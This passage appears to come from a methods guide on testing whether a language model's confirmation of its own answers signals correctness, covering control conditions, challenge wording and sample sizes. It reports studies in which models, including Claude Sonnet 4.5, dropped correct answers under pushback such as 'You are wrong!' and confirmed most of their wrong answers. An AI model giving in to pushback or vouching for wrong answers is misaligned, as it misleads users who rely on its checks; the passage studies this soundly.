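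A useful control is to have the model solve the problem again in a new session and see whether the two answers agree. If agreement predicts a right answer as well as the model's confirmation on review does, the review adds little beyond a second attempt. For measuring the effect of an objection, the control should be the same conversation without the objection, as in Huang and Zhang's experiment.

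The wording of the challenge needs testing too. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, how readily a model gave in to an opposing opinion barely predicted how readily it gave in to a plain challenge. In Saadat and Nemzer's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 9 right answers after "Are you sure?" but 93 after "You are wrong!" A result for one phrase may not apply to another, and Lee's results suggest the same is true of reply length.

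Finally, the test needs enough wrong answers. With 200 problems and 80% accuracy, there are only 40. If the model confirms 36 of them, the true rate at which it confirms wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. If it also confirms 98% of its right answers, a confirmed answer would be right between 80.3% and 83.6% of the time. That range is narrow enough to show that a confirmation adds little evidence that an answer is right, but too wide to show which of two ways of asking for confirmation works better.
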